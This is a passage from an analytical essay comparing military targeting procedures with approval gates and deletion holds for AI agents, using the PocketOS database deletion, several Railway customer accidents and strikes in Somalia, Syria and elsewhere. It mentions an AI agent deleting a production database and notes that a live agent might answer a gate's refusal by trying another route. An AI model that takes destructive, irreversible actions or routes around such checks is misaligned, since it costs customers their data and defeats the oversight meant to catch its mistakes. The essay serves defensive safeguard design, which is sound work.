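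### A harmless deletion

Suppose a developer has finished testing a change and asks an agent to delete the test database, a 5-gigabyte volume called "preview-212." The harness classifies this as irreversible. The live check shows that the volume belongs only to a test environment and that its data last changed six days ago. The volume is on the list of things the agent may delete, because the company put all preview volumes there. The second model allows the deletion because the developer asked for it. All of this takes about ten seconds and requires no human approval.

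If agents delete 20 such volumes a week, the checks add a little over three minutes. Without the list of permitted deletions, the owner would have to approve each one. At a minute each, that would take 20 minutes of the owner's time, and if the owner took 15 minutes on average to answer, the agents would spend five hours a week waiting. By the cost rule from earlier, the possible loss is too small to justify that much time, so the gate is tolerable only with the list.

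The hold also has a cost, because volumes awaiting deletion still take up space. On average the company would be storing:

*20 volumes per week × 2/7 of a week = 5.7 volumes*

That is about 29 gigabytes, which a company would hardly notice but which can matter a lot on a small account. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan described deleting a service and being unable to reinstall it because the old volume still counted toward the storage limit. A host could avoid this by not counting held volumes toward the limit, or by letting the owner, but not the agent, end a hold early.

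Unclear messages create more friction. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* reports that Railway's tools confirmed a deletion while the volume stayed in place and on the bill. A hold could explain this, although the volume also had an unusual fault. An agent given such a message might repeat the command or try a more drastic one, so the reply should state that the volume is on hold and when the hold ends. People can also misunderstand what they can do with a held volume. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to reconnect one to reach its data, but only the restoration link that Railway had emailed to the account's administrators worked.

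### Testing the gate on other accidents

The replay favors the gate, because anyone designing it now knows which facts mattered. For example, the live check looks in every environment because the agent's explanation mentioned a shared ID. Someone designing the check in March might not have thought of that. The replay also assumes that PocketOS would have set up every step correctly and kept it switched on, which is a lot to expect of a small company.

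Accidents that did not influence the gate's design are a fairer test of it. In the same few months, three other Railway customers posted on the company's forum about accidental deletions. None of them blamed an AI agent, but an agent could have made the same mistakes.

In the April 13 case, a database couldn't start because two volumes were connected to it at the same location. The customer meant to delete one but chose the other. The live check would have done much worse here than at PocketOS, because both volumes and the task belonged to production. A second model would have confirmed that the user wanted a volume deleted. The gate would have caught the error only if someone had compared the contents of the two volumes, or if the deleted volume had been on the protected-object list. Even if the gate had missed the error, the hold would have saved the data.

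The second customer was removing empty duplicate projects on June 18 and deleted the live one with them. The live project had been successfully updated about nine minutes before the deletion, according to the times in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026). A live check would probably have stopped the deletion, since an abandoned duplicate would not normally have such recent activity.

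The hold should also have helped, but almost seven weeks after Railway announced it, the company's support staff replied that deletions through the command-line tool or by programs were still immediate and permanent. The announcement was about volumes and this customer had deleted a whole project, so the hold may not have applied, or the reply may have been out of date. Support also did not offer a disaster backup, and could only ask the storage team whether the data still physically existed. Anyone relying on a hold should test it by deleting a disposable volume, and then a disposable project, by every route an agent could use, and trying to restore them.

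In the third case, which docrocket-mad describes in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a command inside the database erased a company's booking, customer and financial records. The volume was intact, so Railway had no volume deletion to hold. The reply marked as the solution explained that the safeguards from the PocketOS case did not apply to such commands. A live check could have found real bookings in the tables, but only if the gate also examined database commands.

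The hold would have saved the data in three of the four accidents, including PocketOS, if it worked as announced and covered whole projects. In the fourth, the company needed a recent copy of the data, and Railway's ordinary volume backups would have been enough. They would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the backups disappeared along with the volume. To guard against that, Railway recommends logical dumps, which are exported copies of a database's contents that a customer can store elsewhere. The third customer suggested that Railway make such exports automatic and block destructive database commands by default.

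## Where does the comparison with targeting fail?

The biggest difference between a strike and an agent's action is that a company can sometimes make the agent's action reversible. A 48-hour hold would have saved the data in three of the four deletions at Railway, even if nobody had noticed the mistake beforehand. Armed forces have no equivalent, because they cannot undo a death. This difference affects which safeguards a company should build first.

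### Making actions reversible

A commander has to put all the care into the decision, while a company can also work on making the action reversible, which often prevents more loss for the same effort. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, which would have prevented about 14% of the losses if every command caused the same loss. A company whose snapshots can restore nine in ten mistaken deletions would prevent about 90%, less the cost of the repairs. Snapshots also help with mistakes that every approver missed. It therefore makes sense to build ways to recover first and save human approval for actions that remain irreversible.

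Approval and reversal can also work together. *POLAR* works out the steps that would reverse an action and shows them before anyone approves it. An approver who can't tell whether a command is right may still notice that the recovery plan depends on a backup the company no longer has.

Recovery can cause new harm, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint can repeat its outside effects unless the system records which ones have already happened. For example, an agent that pays a supplier and then crashes may pay again after the restart. *AgentRewind* (2026) gives the restored agent information from its previous attempts, which could help it avoid paying twice but wouldn't reverse the first payment.

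Some actions will stay irreversible whatever engineers do. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools, of which 203 can change something, and classed 115 of those 203 (57%) as irreversible. The ratings are drafts and don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that many actions will still need approval gates.

### How much harm is acceptable?

The law of war limits civilian harm but doesn't forbid all of it, and it requires only feasible precautions. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* gives the example of a drone that could help verify a target but is needed more urgently elsewhere.

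The American estimation method has a similar allowance. According to law professor Gregory McNeal's *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, it aims to keep the probability of seriously wounding or killing non-combatants below 10%. If a force carried out 100 strikes at a probability of 9% each, the expected number that seriously hurt or killed civilians would be:

*100 × 0.09 = 9*

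All 100 strikes would have met the standard, but a company whose agents took 100 irreversible actions a week at the same risk would damage a customer's data about nine times a week.

Commanders accept some risk of harm in return for a military advantage. An AI agent that deletes the wrong database benefits no one, and a company has no general right to destroy a customer's records because it considers a project worth the loss. Companies can copy the military's steps, such as estimating the harm and referring the worst cases to more senior people, but they should set their own limits on how much harm to accept.

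### Who answers for a mistake?

Each strike has a commander who approved it and can face punishment under military law, but punishment is uncertain. The military disciplined 16 people after Kunduz and nobody after Kabul. 1619 Education quotes a man who watched a mission against the Somali armed group al-Shabaab on live video and knew that civilians had died. He expected an investigation, but "nothing came of it." The same article cites a 2020 study which found that most civilian casualty incidents since 2001 had not been investigated.

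With an agent, even formal responsibility can be unclear. After the PocketOS deletion, the model's developer, the coding tool's maker, the cloud host and PocketOS could each truthfully say that another company might have prevented the loss. A company that uses agents should therefore specify in its contracts who maintains each safeguard and who pays if it fails. The obvious choice is whoever controls the safeguard, so a cloud host would be responsible for its recovery window and the customer for its own passwords.

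Armed forces may soon have the same difficulty. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* raises the question of who is accountable when a military AI agent makes a mistake. After Minab, Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data, which shows how accountability can become disputed.

### More actions and better tests

The United States carried out more than 91,000 airstrikes in the first 20 years of its war on terror, according to an Airwars count cited by 1619 Education. That is about 12 a day. Hudson puts the number of American strikes in the war with Iran at 13,500. By comparison, about 8,000 tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of just under a million, which covered only some of the calls that agents made.

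If one action in 1,000 is wrong, a force that carries out 12 strikes a day takes more than two years to make ten mistakes, while a company whose agents take 10,000 irreversible actions a day makes ten every day. The company can't convene a board for each action, but it can learn from its mistakes much faster. This is an advantage only if most of the mistakes are small, because a mistake like losing the customer database does too much damage to be an acceptable way to learn.

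Companies can also test a gate on recorded sessions before using it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with 2,158 runs from two public benchmarks. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their gate would have required approval for that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing would have required it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The improvement came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

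Catching 29 out of 29 doesn't prove that a gate never misses. Statisticians use a rough rule for tests without a single failure, which gives the highest rate of failure that is still plausible:

*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / number of cases*

For 29 cases this is about 10%, assuming they resemble the attacks the gate will meet later. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 dangerous cases with no misses, and it could collect or write that many. An army can test parts of its procedure too. McNeal's *Guest Post* says that the collateral damage method rests partly on research and experiments. But a weapons test can't show whether a building in a target folder is a barracks, and an army is unlikely to have 3,000 folders with known errors.

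In a replay, the recorded agent can't react to the gate, while a live agent might respond to a refusal by trying another route. All of the recorded runs also came from one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Replays are good for comparing rules, but a company still needs live trials to find out what its agents do when a gate stops them.

### How good is the military evidence?

Investigations begin after something has visibly gone wrong, so they provide little evidence of how many errors the checks prevent. Suppose a force strikes about 1,000 targets and hits one wrong building. The checks may have missed the only wrong target proposed, or they may have removed 99 of 100 wrong targets. An investigation of the mistaken strike could read the same in both cases, although the checks worked far better in the second.

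Secrecy makes this worse. The Joint Staff updated its targeting doctrine in September 2024 as part of an effort to include lessons about civilian harm (DoD Inspector General, 2026), but the newest edition that outsiders can read is from 2018. The update may have fixed some of that edition's weaknesses. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by early December, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025.

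Official death counts are also hard to rely on. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from American actions there since 2007, while US forces had confirmed five. Airwars gets its figures from local reports, which it grades for reliability. The Intercept (2020) described a strike near Jilib in which Africa Command said it had killed no civilians, but Airwars found a journalist's tweet about his injured relatives and local reports that named a dead 17-year-old girl. At the time, the command was reassessing several earlier strikes because of Airwars' findings.

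The gap between military and outside counts of civilian deaths is smaller in Yemen. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the military accepted killing 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention center in two 2025 strikes. Airwars had counted at least 84 deaths at the port. The military can evidently reach a figure close to outside counts when it accepts that an incident happened, so the larger problem may be the incidents it never accepts.

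The American military is also losing some of its means of checking whether its strikes harmed civilians. In May 2026, the commander in charge of the war with Iran said that his forces could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The Inspector General had reported that the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm before it came into use. Just Security mentions doubts about the Inspector General's political independence, and a former Pentagon official called the report a "whitewash," so the critics think the situation is worse than the report describes.

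### Did early AI targeting reduce harm in Somalia?

Project Maven reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017, with software that detected people and vehicles in drone video. In November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after it, in an analysis for Airwars that The Intercept published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow by division:

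| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 strikes to just over 1 in 5 could be chance, because the counts are small (roughly 9 of 64 strikes, then about 31 of 153).

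Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The new rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Airwars may also have attributed some strikes by other forces to the United States. According to a critique in Hiiraan Online, Airwars's broad criteria can lead to this error when several forces are fighting in the same area.

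Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is a fair answer to people who say it did, but it isn't evidence that Maven caused the deaths. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used the software. The same figures can't prove that the looser rules caused the rise either, because Maven arrived so soon after the rules changed.

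Researchers have had similar trouble with the stricter rule, near certainty. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan, says scholars had used the same casualty data to support opposite claims about whether the rule saved civilians.

A case from Syria tells us more about how such software can contribute to harm. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it. Similarly, an AI agent may find old files faster than a person could, but finding them doesn't show that nobody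 needs them.

### Do the procedures mainly make harm look legitimate?

One objection to using targeting as a model is that its procedures mostly make harm look respectable. A 2018 strike in Somalia supports this view. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), a Pentagon inquiry acknowledged that the strike killed a woman and a child but found that the force had followed its standard procedures. Following those procedures protected the people who carried out the strike but not the victims.

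Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, compares a military AI agent to a police officer who withholds a suspect's alibi from the prosecutor. The prosecutor makes the formal decision in good faith, but the officer has in effect already made it. Davidovic argues that requiring a person's approval in these conditions gives only the appearance of safety and accountability.

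The record only partly supports the objection. If the checks approved everything, nobody would need to avoid them. But one unit in Syria mostly used the self-defense route, where nobody would refuse a strike, and commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings before the Minab strike. The procedures also leave records. Without the no-strike list, outsiders would have found it much harder to show what went wrong in Kunduz.

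The objection is still a good warning to companies. A prompt that most people approve without understanding does little for safety but lets the seller of an agent say that the user agreed. A company that wants to show its approval step is more than a formality should publish how many planted dangerous requests its approvers refuse.

### Do the procedures work when people follow them?

The opposite objection is that the military's procedures are sound and that disasters happen when people skip them. McNeal writes that the estimation process "dramatically reduces" collateral damage when forces follow it. Six cases give a rough test of the claim about skipping:

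| Case | Did people skip a required check? |
|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | Reviewers checked the databases, but the databases were wrong |
| Tornado, 2003 | No, according to American investigators |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Yes, the crew left without a briefing or the no-strike list |
| Somalia, 2018 | No, according to the Pentagon inquiry |
| Kabul, 2021 | The team made mistakes, but mainly by misreading what it saw |
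| Minab, 2026 | Reportedly yes, but the record had been wrong for years |

Skipped checks explain Kunduz well and may explain part of Minab, but they don't explain the other four cases. These official findings call for some caution, because a finding that people followed the procedure protects them, while a finding that they skipped it protects the institution.

McNeal also concedes that forces can't always follow the process in combat. If a check catches 95% of errors but people carry it out only 80% of the time, it catches:

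*0.95 × 0.80 = 76%*

The true figure is lower if people skip the check mainly when they are in a hurry, when errors are more likely. If people often can't follow a procedure, the procedure is partly to blame for what happens when they skip it.

A targeting procedure also needs staff and training. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm had 11 objectives, and the Inspector General found that the department had not fully met any of them by the September 2025 deadline. The Joint Staff disputed that finding for one objective. The Army revived a school for red teams in 2023 but later stopped funding the instructors. Military officials told the Inspector General that such cuts increase the risk of civilian casualties.

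An agent's harness can block a deletion until every check has finished, whereas nothing physically prevented the Kunduz crew from taking off without the no-strike list. Software loses this advantage if users switch the checks off, as some Claude Code users do.
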